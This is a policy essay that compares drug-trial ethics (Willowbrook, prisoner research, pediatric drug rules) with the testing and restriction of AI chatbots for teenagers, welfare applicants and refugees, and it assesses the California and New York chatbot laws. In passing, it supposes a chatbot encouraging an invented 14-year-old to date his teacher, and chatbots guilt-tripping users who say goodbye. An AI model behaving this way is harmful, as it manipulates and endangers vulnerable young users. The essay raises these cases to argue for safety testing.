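Companies also run experiments that fall between a trial and a release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the American rules on human research apply mainly to studies that receive federal money or support an application to the FDA. A chatbot company that tests two versions on its own customers may not need a review board's approval. The nonprofit Koko offered counseling written by GPT-3, an early language model, to 4,000 people who had sought mental health support from it. The newspaper Dawn reports that Koko's co-founder concluded that "simulated empathy feels weird, empty," and then had to defend the experiment against widespread criticism.

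A randomized trial of companion chatbots in 15-year-olds would face stricter limits than one in adults. Under federal rules, a review board can ordinarily approve research on children only if it may benefit them directly or its risks are at most slightly above minimal. Other studies need review by an expert panel and approval from a senior official. Many ethicists also ask for clinical equipoise, meaning that the available evidence does not favor any of the options being compared. Experts disagree about companions, so assigning teenagers at random could be fair. A trial that took companions away from half of a group of existing users would be easier to defend than one that introduced companions to teenagers who had never tried them.

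A product can be tested without being put on sale. Before a new drug is approved, regulators keep it from nearly everyone but let selected people take it in trials. A state could likewise keep companion chatbots from nearly all minors but let selected minors use them in trials.

### Who needs pushing

Drug companies saved money by leaving women and children out of trials, so Congress had to push them to study children.

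A companion company earns more from every teenager who stays, and developers of small companion sites sought out the ones Character.AI had turned away. Since such companies already have a reason to let teenagers in, a law modeled on the pediatric drug rules should require them to study what happens to those teenagers and publish the results, rather than require them to provide access. A company that earns little from minors and fears lawsuits over them has different motives, and may shut them out of a useful product for much the same reasons that drug companies did.

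### Changing models, slow harms and substitutes

Researchers in Botswana needed four more years of births to clear the HIV drug dolutegravir, and the answer was still useful because an approved drug remains the same molecule for decades. A chatbot company may replace its model several times in four years, so a trial's results can be out of date by the time they appear. Researchers can partly avoid this by testing features that outlast any one model, as the British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots did. Its findings should matter for any chatbot that seeks a relationship with its users. Researchers can then use test conversations to check each new version in days.

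The ability to change an AI product is an advantage once someone has found a fault in it. A company can stop an AI tutor from flattering students and still have it teach algebra, whereas nobody could remove the property of thalidomide that deformed children's limbs and keep its sedative effect. Drug regulators often had to allow or withhold a whole product, apart from adjusting the dose, but AI regulators have less excuse for doing so.

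Slow harm is a problem for trials of both drugs and AI. Dependence on an AI companion might take many months to develop, while the main chatbot trials lasted four to eight weeks. The drug DES caused cancers that appeared in the daughters of the women who took it, long after any trial would have ended. Medical researchers look for such harms by following people after a drug goes on sale. One drawback of banning teenagers from AI companions is that those who hide their use are harder to follow.

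A better reason for caution is that AI companions could affect people who never use them. If half a class spends its evenings with chatbots, the other half may have fewer friends to call. A trial that compares individual students could miss this effect, so researchers would have to compare whole schools.

The largest difference is how much people lose when they are denied access. Thousands of South African women could have died if they had been kept off dolutegravir. A teenager who cannot use one chatbot can use another, or a textbook. The first premise of the access argument, that a withheld benefit is a loss, is therefore much weaker for most chatbots than for most drugs. It is stronger for a blind person who relies on descriptions of photos, or for someone with depression who has no prospect of seeing a therapist. But substitutes also weaken the case for a ban, because people can more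 easily switch to something worse.

### Willowbrook

Medical researchers have wrongly left people out of studies, but they have also used people who could hardly refuse, as in the Tuskegee study. Anyone who cites this history to argue for access has to address that exploitation too.

From 1956 to 1972, researchers from New York University deliberately gave hepatitis to children at the Willowbrook State School, an overcrowded institution on Staten Island for people with intellectual disabilities. They admitted about 48 children a year to their unit, most of them aged three to ten. *The Willowbrook Letters* (Goldby, Krugman and colleagues, 1971), an exchange in a British medical journal, includes a defense by Saul Krugman, who led the work. He gave four reasons:

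1. The children were "bound to be exposed" to the same virus in the institution.
2. In the research unit they would escape the other infections that were common there.
3. They would probably have a mild illness and then be immune.
4. Only children whose parents had given informed consent took part.

Stephen Goldby had already answered all of them in the letter that started the argument. He thought that it was wrong to experiment on a child who could not benefit, whatever the parents said, and that a pediatrician's duty was to improve conditions at the school instead of using them for research. M. H. Pappworth doubted that the parents had consented freely. They had heard that the school was full, then a week or two later that the hepatitis unit had places.

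The theologian Paul Ramsey asked why the researchers had not asked the school's staff to take part. Nearly 1,000 adults worked there, and if exposure was as widespread as the researchers believed, many of them were exposed to the virus too and could have consented for themselves. Ramsey also objected that the researchers withheld gamma globulin, an injection already known to give some protection, from children in the comparison groups.

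Krugman's first reason, which has the same form as the claim that teenagers will use chatbots anyway, was wrong. A review of Sydney Halpern's book *Dangerous Medicine* in The New York Review of Books reports that two researchers later used Krugman's own published data to estimate the risk of infection outside the study at between 30 and 53 percent. Of every 100 children he infected, roughly 47 to 70 might otherwise have escaped infection. He also injected some children with hepatitis B, a more dangerous virus that was not spreading at the school.

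Even if every child had been certain to catch hepatitis, that would have been a reason to study those who caught it or to clean up the school. Similarly, if many teenagers already use companion chatbots, researchers have good reason to study them, but a company has no excuse for recruiting more. Anyone who says that a group will use a product regardless should say what share of the group will and how they know.

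Krugman had a better argument for his measles research, which offered protection to the children who took part, than for his hepatitis studies, which gave children a disease. Measles epidemics had struck the school every two years, and one in 1960 killed 60 people. His team tested a new vaccine there, and he reported no measles cases after 1963.

Willowbrook was part of a 30-year program that enrolled more than 3,700 people in institutions, over 800 of them children. Nobody followed their health afterward, so the number who died of liver disease is unknown.

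### Prisoners who wanted the research to continue

The 1962 drug law, which made companies wary of enrolling women, also increased their demand for prisoners. *Nature of Research Involving Prisoners*, part of a 1976 report by the national commission that later wrote the Belmont Report, explains that the law required companies to test new drugs on healthy volunteers under controlled conditions. Prisons could supply both. In a 1975 survey, 16 of 51 drug companies used prisoners, and 14 of those 16 tested 71 substances on nearly 3,600 prisoners in Phase I trials.

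Members of the commission visited the state prison at Jackson, Michigan, where two companies had put up their own research buildings. *Site Visits to Prisons* describes their interviews with 80 prisoners, both participants and nonparticipants. The participants' main motive was money, and their main complaint was low pay. Everyone the commission interviewed wanted the research to continue. Taking part was something of a privilege at Jackson. Men from the prison's honor blocks were heavily overrepresented in the research pool, and Black men made up only 31 percent of it, compared with 68 percent of the other prisoners.

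Critics told the commission that consent in prison could not be free. Matthew Myers of the American Civil Liberties Union's prison project argued that men might volunteer because they needed money for necessities, wanted to escape the routine or believed it would help them get parole, whatever the official policy was. The men understood their situation better than the commission did, but the prison controlled their other choices. Better pay for ordinary prison work would have made their consent more convincing, and a ban on research did not raise that pay.

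Regulators mostly chose restriction. An Institute of Medicine committee later recommended weighing the risks and benefits of each study instead of using the existing category-based approach. Rules meant to protect people with intellectual disabilities have also worked against them. A study covered by Clinical Trials Arena found that almost 75 percent of late-stage trials funded by NIH have criteria that directly or indirectly exclude them. Maya Sabatello, who worked on the study, says researchers often treat the protective rules written after abuses like those at Willowbrook as a reason to leave these people out.

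### Amsterdam's welfare applicants

Some AI projects repeat the older mistake of drug trials by testing a system on people who cannot easily refuse. Amsterdam's attempt to predict which welfare applications needed investigating is the best-documented example and was among the most careful.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts how the city trained a model called Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, to produce a risk score. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

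The city consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 members that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. But in March 2022 it called for the project to end, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and applicants who disliked the experiment could hardly avoid it by not applying, because they needed the money to live on.

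An early version of the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers reweighted the data, and on past cases the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared. In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, with an employee checking the results. In the pilot, the model was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city stopped the pilot that November.

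Accounts of the pilot differ. The journalists, who had obtained the model and its results, found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at choosing whom to flag. The project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, a site hosted by the city, says that the model seemed to work better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and calls the analysis of bias inconclusive. Both accounts report that the city could not rule out discrimination.

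Smart Check had much stronger safeguards than Willowbrook. The city set out in advance what the model had to achieve, kept a person in charge of each case and stopped when the results were bad. The live test also revealed a problem that tests on old data had missed, which is a good argument for running pilots. But the council representing the people who bore the risk could only give advice and could not stop the project. Ending the experiment spared applicants the model's mistakes, but the city then returned to caseworkers, who by its own analysis were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

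### Refugees, asylum seekers and prisoners

A smaller project had fewer safeguards. In March 2016 the California start-up X2AI launched Karim, an Arabic-language therapy chatbot for Syrian refugees in Lebanon, and reportedly tried it on 60 people. Madianou (2021), in *Nonhuman humanitarianism*, points out that Karim was a pared-down version of the company's American chatbot, Tess, which supplemented the work of human therapists. The refugees had no therapists to back Karim up, although war had probably left many of them in greater need. The company also got favorable press coverage.

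Lebanon's lack of therapists was a good reason to test a chatbot there, but it did not justify testing it with less supervision than Americans had. Nobody knows whether Karim helped the refugees who used it, which weakens any argument X2AI could have made that some help was better than none. Madianou's evidence comes from aid workers, developers and others in the field, not from those refugees.

*GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot trial with Afghan women, shows that better practice is possible in very difficult conditions. The researchers could not get approval from an ethics committee in Afghanistan, so they got it from one at Kyoto University. They explained the study to each woman and got her consent, and the chatbot began every conversation by telling the user that it was not human.

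British officials plan to use AI on people with even less power to refuse. In 2027, the Home Office plans to start using software that estimates age from a photograph when asylum seekers say they are children (Jha, *Classified Before Heard*, 2026). In *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026), Human Rights Watch calls for the plan to be scrapped because the technology did worse on some groups, notably Africans, in the Home Office's own tests.

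The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that journalists examined test results for the contractor's system and found that it had classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds in American border photos as adults. An official will make the final decision, but a child whom a border official mistakes for an adult can lose housing and care, a worse harm than the loss of some features when a chatbot's age check mistakes an adult for a child. Testing on existing photographs was the right first step because it put nobody at risk, but the results are a strong reason not to try the system on real asylum seekers.

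The company Securus has trained AI to detect plans for crimes, using years of calls by inmates in American prisons. Callers hear that the line is recorded, an arrangement that Bianca Tylek of the advocacy group Worth Rises calls "coercive consent," according to Futurism. The men at Jackson could refuse a drug study and lose only the pay, but a prisoner who refuses to use a recorded line may lose contact with his family.

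### Which AI restrictions the history counts against

The history of drug trials is strongest as evidence against rules that exclude a group from a useful product and leave nobody responsible for studying those who use it anyway. A law barring minors from all general-purpose AI assistants would be the clearest example. One company's age limit does less harm because teenagers can use other assistants, but it gives the company the same excuse not to study how its product affects teenagers who use it despite the limit.

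The comparison with drug trials gives no reason to object to most feature restrictions. For example, a rule against chatbots making users feel guilty when they say goodbye withholds nothing of value, and researchers can still study everyone who uses the rest of the product.

Barring minors from companion chatbots is a closer case. The benefits are uncertain, the possible harm is serious and most teenagers have other company. Regulators would keep a comparable drug off the market during trials. The comparison therefore supports a temporary bar with required studies. It counts against New York's law, which has no end date and does not require anyone to study the teenagers it affects.

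Medicine's record also supports firm limits on trying out AI on welfare applicants, asylum seekers and prisoners. Where people cannot realistically refuse, someone independent should be able to stop the project on their behalf, a power Amsterdam's council lacked. But these limits should govern how researchers run studies without ruling them out. Syrian refugees who cannot find a therapist have more reason than most to want to know whether a chatbot helps, and a trial with clinicians on call could show whether it does.

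## How to judge a protective restriction

Regulators deciding whether to keep a group away from a product usually don't know yet whether it harms that group. They can ban it for the whole group, or let a few members try it under supervision and decide afterward. A short calculation shows when each choice is better.

### Comparing a ban with testing first

Suppose 100,000 teenagers (N) would use a new companion chatbot if they could. Each would get a benefit (b) of 1, but there is a 10 percent chance (p) that the chatbot is harmful, in which case each would also suffer a harm (h) of 20 on the same scale. The expected harm per teenager is 2, twice the benefit, so using the untested chatbot isn't worth the risk.

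If everyone obeyed a ban, nobody would gain or lose anything. But some teenagers would find a way in. If u stands for use despite exclusion, the share of the group that uses the product anyway, the expected result of a ban is:

*uN*(*b* − *ph*)

If u is 0.3, then 30,000 teenagers lose an average of 1 each, for a total of −30,000.

The alternative is to test the chatbot on 1,000 teenagers (n) while the others wait. If the test detects harm, nobody else gets the chatbot. Otherwise everyone does. With s as the chance that testing detects the harm if there is any, the expected result is:

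*n*(*b* − *ph*) + (1 − *p*)(*N* − *n*)*b* + *p*(1 − *s*)(*N* − *n*)(*b* − *h*)

On average, the participants lose 1,000 in total. The chance that the chatbot is safe for the other 99,000 teenagers adds 89,100. The calculation also includes the chance that the chatbot is harmful and the test misses it, in which case each of the 99,000 loses 19.

| Policy | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Ban that everyone obeys | 0 |
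| Ban that 30 percent get around | −30,000 |
| Testing first, harm always detected | 88,100 |
| Testing first, harm detected half the time | −5,950 |
| Opening the chatbot to everyone untested | −100,000 |

A test that detects harm half the time does better than the leaky ban but worse than the perfect one. A test needs about a 37 percent chance of detecting the harm to match the leaky ban, and about 53 percent to match the perfect ban.

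These thresholds change with the danger. If the chance of harm were 30 percent instead of 10, a test would have to detect the harm 89 percent of the time to match a perfect ban. If the chance stayed at 10 percent but the size of the harm were only 5, the average user would benefit on balance even without a test, and testing first would be better than any ban. People who agree on the ethics may therefore still disagree about a ban because they estimate these numbers differently.

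### How leaky bans are and how much tests miss

Nobody has measured how many teenagers would get around a law against companion chatbots, but Australia has data on a similar law. Since December 10, 2025, social media platforms there have had to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. eSafety, the national online safety regulator, found that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 percent to 42.1 percent in about three months, a drop of only about a fifth. If a chatbot ban reduced use by that little, testing chatbots first would be the better policy even if the tests had just an 11 percent chance of detecting the harm.

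Fewer children may get around Australia's social media ban over time. The figures come from a survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents, according to Internet Retailing, and cover only the ban's first months. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the regulator blamed platforms for ineffective age checks, and that the government plans to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars. But the ban looks even weaker when children who used the platforms without an account are included, since total use fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent.

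The survey also provides limited evidence on whether banned children move to something worse. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in the children's use of AI chatbots. But most of them were still using social media, so few had a reason to look for a substitute.

Rarer harms are harder to detect. Suppose a harmful chatbot does nothing to most users but causes one in 1,000 a loss of 20,000, which is still an average of 20 each. A trial of 1,000 teenagers would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one such case, and a trial of 3,000 would have a 95 percent chance. If researchers recognized every case in the trial, the larger trial would raise the expected result from about 19,000 to about 75,000. The expected loss to participants would rise only from 1,000 to 3,000.

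Researchers would not always recognize a harm that occurred during a trial. One suicide attempt among 1,000 teenagers could easily have another cause, and in Botswana four birth defects made a safe HIV drug look dangerous. The chance of detecting a harm is therefore lower than the chance of it occurring during the trial, which is a good reason to keep following users after the trial ends.

### What the calculation leaves out

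The formula for testing assumes that once a test detects harm, nobody outside the trial uses the chatbot. That is realistic if the company repairs it or withdraws it for everyone. But if the state only bans it for teenagers, 30 percent of them may get around that ban too. Testing then needs a 53 percent chance of detecting the harm to match even the leaky ban, and this threshold is the same however many teenagers evade the bans. So evasion favors testing only if the results change the product or persuade people to stop using it.

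The formula also assumes that a test never condemns a safe chatbot. A one-in-ten chance of that mistake would cost 8,910.

The sum of gains and losses doesn't show who gains and who loses. In the example, 1,000 participants accept an average loss so that 99,000 others can benefit. Adults may volunteer for that, but the American rules on research with children would probably forbid it, so researchers would have to make a trial with children safer than ordinary use.

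Compensation can spread the burden of any harm that remains. The federal fund for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on vaccines, had accepted 11,233 claims by August 2024 and paid out about $5 billion, according to Serota and colleagues. A levy on chatbot companies could finance a similar fund for people injured in trials.

The calculation also assumes that the chatbot must be allowed or banned as a whole. If removing one feature cut the benefit by a fifth and the harm by nine-tenths, opening the altered chatbot to everyone would yield 60,000 without any test. To match that result, a test of the original chatbot would need an 85 percent chance of detecting the harm.

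Finally, not all teenagers wait for a trial to end. Suppose the trial took up half the chatbot's time on the market, and 30 percent of the teenagers outside it used the chatbot meanwhile. Even a perfect test would then yield only about 29,000 instead of 88,100. This matters for chatbots because companies replace their models often.

### Four questions to ask about any rule

Legislators rarely have numbers for p, h, u or s. They can still ask four questions about a proposed rule:

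1. Does it bind the maker or the user?
2. Does it remove a feature or a person?
3. Does it generate evidence?
4. Does it expire?

A rule that makes a company change its product also protects teenagers who lie about their age. Terms of service that bar minors don't protect a 15-year-old who ignores them, because the chatbot she uses hasn't changed.

Removing a harmful feature can reduce the harm while keeping most of the benefit, which is lost when people are barred from the product altogether. The GUARD Act would bar minors from using AI companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously in April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) objects that many companions could help minors as tutors, coaches or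 therapists. The objection is fairly weak for tutors, which don't need to act like friends, and untested for therapists, since the main trials enrolled adults.

The question about evidence matters most, because evidence can show that the answers to the others were wrong. Even a restriction that excludes a whole group can do well on this question. Australia's social media rule bars children from having accounts, but the regulator surveyed families just before the rule took effect and is following more than 4,000 children and family members for two years, so Australians will find out if it fails.

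An end date forces legislators to look at that evidence. Without one, a restriction can outlast the reasons for it, as the FDA's 1977 advice on women in early drug trials did for years. But if there is no evidence to review, legislators will only repeat the old argument. Some rules, such as a ban on chatbots urging children to kill themselves, don't need an end date because there is no reason to reconsider them.

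### How medicine lets people in gradually

Drug researchers have developed several ways to include people at higher risk without exposing many of them at once. Zaaijer and Groen describe three that replaced the blanket exclusion of women who could become pregnant. Animal reproduction studies guide the dose and its timing. Researchers then enroll women in stages that depend on the results. During the trial, they repeat pregnancy tests and record contraception or abstinence.

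Test conversations with invented teenagers, like those Andrew Clark ran, are the closest thing to an animal study for a chatbot. Neither can prove a product safe, but if a chatbot encourages an invented 14-year-old to date his teacher, the company should fix that before real teenagers join a trial.

A trial could then begin with 17-year-olds, with staff reading every message before it goes out, as human tutors did in the British trial of an AI tutor. If the staff rarely had to change anything, they could start reading messages afterward instead, and younger teenagers could join. This supervision lowers the risk to participants, which might bring the trial within the limits on research with children. But it also makes the product safer in the early stages than it would be when teenagers used it at home, so the last stage has to resemble ordinary use.

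Pregnancy tests allow researchers to enroll women who might become pregnant instead of turning all of them away. Researchers repeat the tests because a woman can become pregnant during the trial. Researchers testing a chatbot could similarly ask participants about suicidal thoughts at the start and every week, with a clinician ready to step in, as staff had to in the Therabot trial. A questionnaire is less reliable than a pregnancy test because a teenager can hide how she feels.

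Small dosing studies measure how the body handles a drug. Campbell and Hind recommend them as an early step for pregnant women. They also report that eight hours after a standard dose of a common sleeping pill, presumably zolpidem, 15 percent of women still had enough of the drug in their blood to impair them, compared with 3 percent of men. A small dosing study that tested the blood of about 100 women and 100 men would usually detect a difference that large.

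For a chatbot, the dose could be the time spent on it or the strength of a feature. The British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots tested different strengths of a feature with adults. A smaller study could test the weaker settings with older teenagers. Another could compare daily limits of one, two and three hours, which would help legislators choose a limit.

Extrapolation plans reduce the number of children who have to take part in studies. A company that must study its drug in children can instead justify applying some of its adult data to them, as Serota and colleagues explain. An AI company could do the same by stating which adult results it relies on, why they should hold for minors and what would show that they don't. It could reasonably assume that a chatbot gets the same algebra problem right whether the user is 15 or 50, but not that 15-year-olds and adults become attached to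 an AI companion in the same way. Developers can check such an assumption by reserving children's data for testing, as the celiac researchers did.

A company that makes a teen version of a chatbot by switching off a few features of the adult one is guessing that teenagers need a weaker version of the same thing. Doctors made a similar guess when they scaled doses of the antibiotic chloramphenicol down to a baby's weight, and the drug harmed some babies. The company may be right, but it has to test the teen version with teenagers to find out.

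### Reporting results for each group

These studies don't help an excluded group if the company publishes only an overall result. Standards for subgroup analysis in AI exist, but they are mostly voluntary. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short documents in which developers report how well a model works for different groups. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for research on medical prediction models, includes reporting results for key subgroups. Neither can make a company collect enough data on children to give a clear answer.

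A standard must also define "child." Zapotoczny and colleagues point out that the FDA's device center counts everyone under 22 as pediatric, while its drug center stops at 16. The FDA recommends age ranges for children's devices, but only 15 of 116 AI devices labeled for people under 22 followed them. Two companies that report results "in children" can therefore mean different age groups.

Chatbot companies could soon report safety incidents separately for each age band. Under California law, phones and other devices will send apps the user's age band: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

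Campbell and Hind would have drug trials analyze results separately by sex unless the research team can justify not doing so. They suggest asking "Can we justify ignorance?" instead of "Can we justify exclusion?" The same default would suit AI. A company with no results for teenagers would have to say so and explain why, so parents would at least know that the product hadn't been checked for that age group.

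### A law that passes and a law that fails

California's chatbot law of September 2026 does reasonably well on the four questions, and New York's does badly.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Maker or user? | Maker | Maker |
| Feature or person? | Features, but companies that bar minors have far fewer duties | Features in general assistants; in effect, minors from companion chatbots |
| Evidence? | Risk assessments, interface tests and audits | Complaints from the public |
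| End date? | None | None |

California named its chatbot law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, and OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes some general assistants. Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027.

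California's law (text in CalMatters, 2026) requires companies that let minors use their chatbots to take reasonable measures against a list of behaviors, such as simulating romantic interest or discouraging breaks. It restricts only "excessive" flattery, while New York's law prohibits all flattery. Memory of earlier conversations is off by default, but a chatbot may use information it needs to keep a child safe. A chatbot in California can therefore remember a teenager's peanut allergy, while New York's law seems to forbid this after 12 hours.

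By default, a minor in California can chat for one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these limits, so a 17-year-old whose parents won't link an account can't exceed them, even for homework.

California's law meets this standard mainly because it generates evidence. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risk of harm to children and record how it tested for that risk. A company that relied only on public benchmarks must explain why. From 2028, companies must also test every two years whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. Independent auditors will check compliance from 2029.

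This evidence has gaps. The risk assessment can consist entirely of test conversations, because the law doesn't require a study of what happens to real teenagers. The required tests with children cover only the design of the safety features. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032, and this exemption probably covers most of the small companion sites that recruited teenagers from Character.AI. The full audit reports stay confidential, and the public gets only a summary.

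The biggest weakness is the exemption for companies that bar minors. Eichen and Leong explain that these companies only have to check ages and publish a description of how they do it. A company that earns little from teenagers can avoid the risk assessments and audits by barring minors, and then has no duty to study those who get in anyway. A drug company, by contrast, cannot avoid the pediatric research law just by labeling its drug for adults. California could narrow the exemption by requiring a risk assessment from any company whose chatbot many minors still use.

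New York's law fails mainly because it produces little evidence. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) requires the attorney general to run a complaints website. Complaints can show that something went wrong, but not how often, or whether teenagers are better off. The attorney general can add features to the prohibited list by regulation but can't remove any of the 12 already on it. If the rule on health information turned out to endanger children, only the legislature could fix it.

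Two amendments would make New York's law an acceptable protective restriction. The first would fund independent researchers to follow teenagers for several years. The second would end the most doubtful prohibitions after the study unless legislators renewed them. The study would work best if it included a survey done before the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, like the one Australia ran before its ban.
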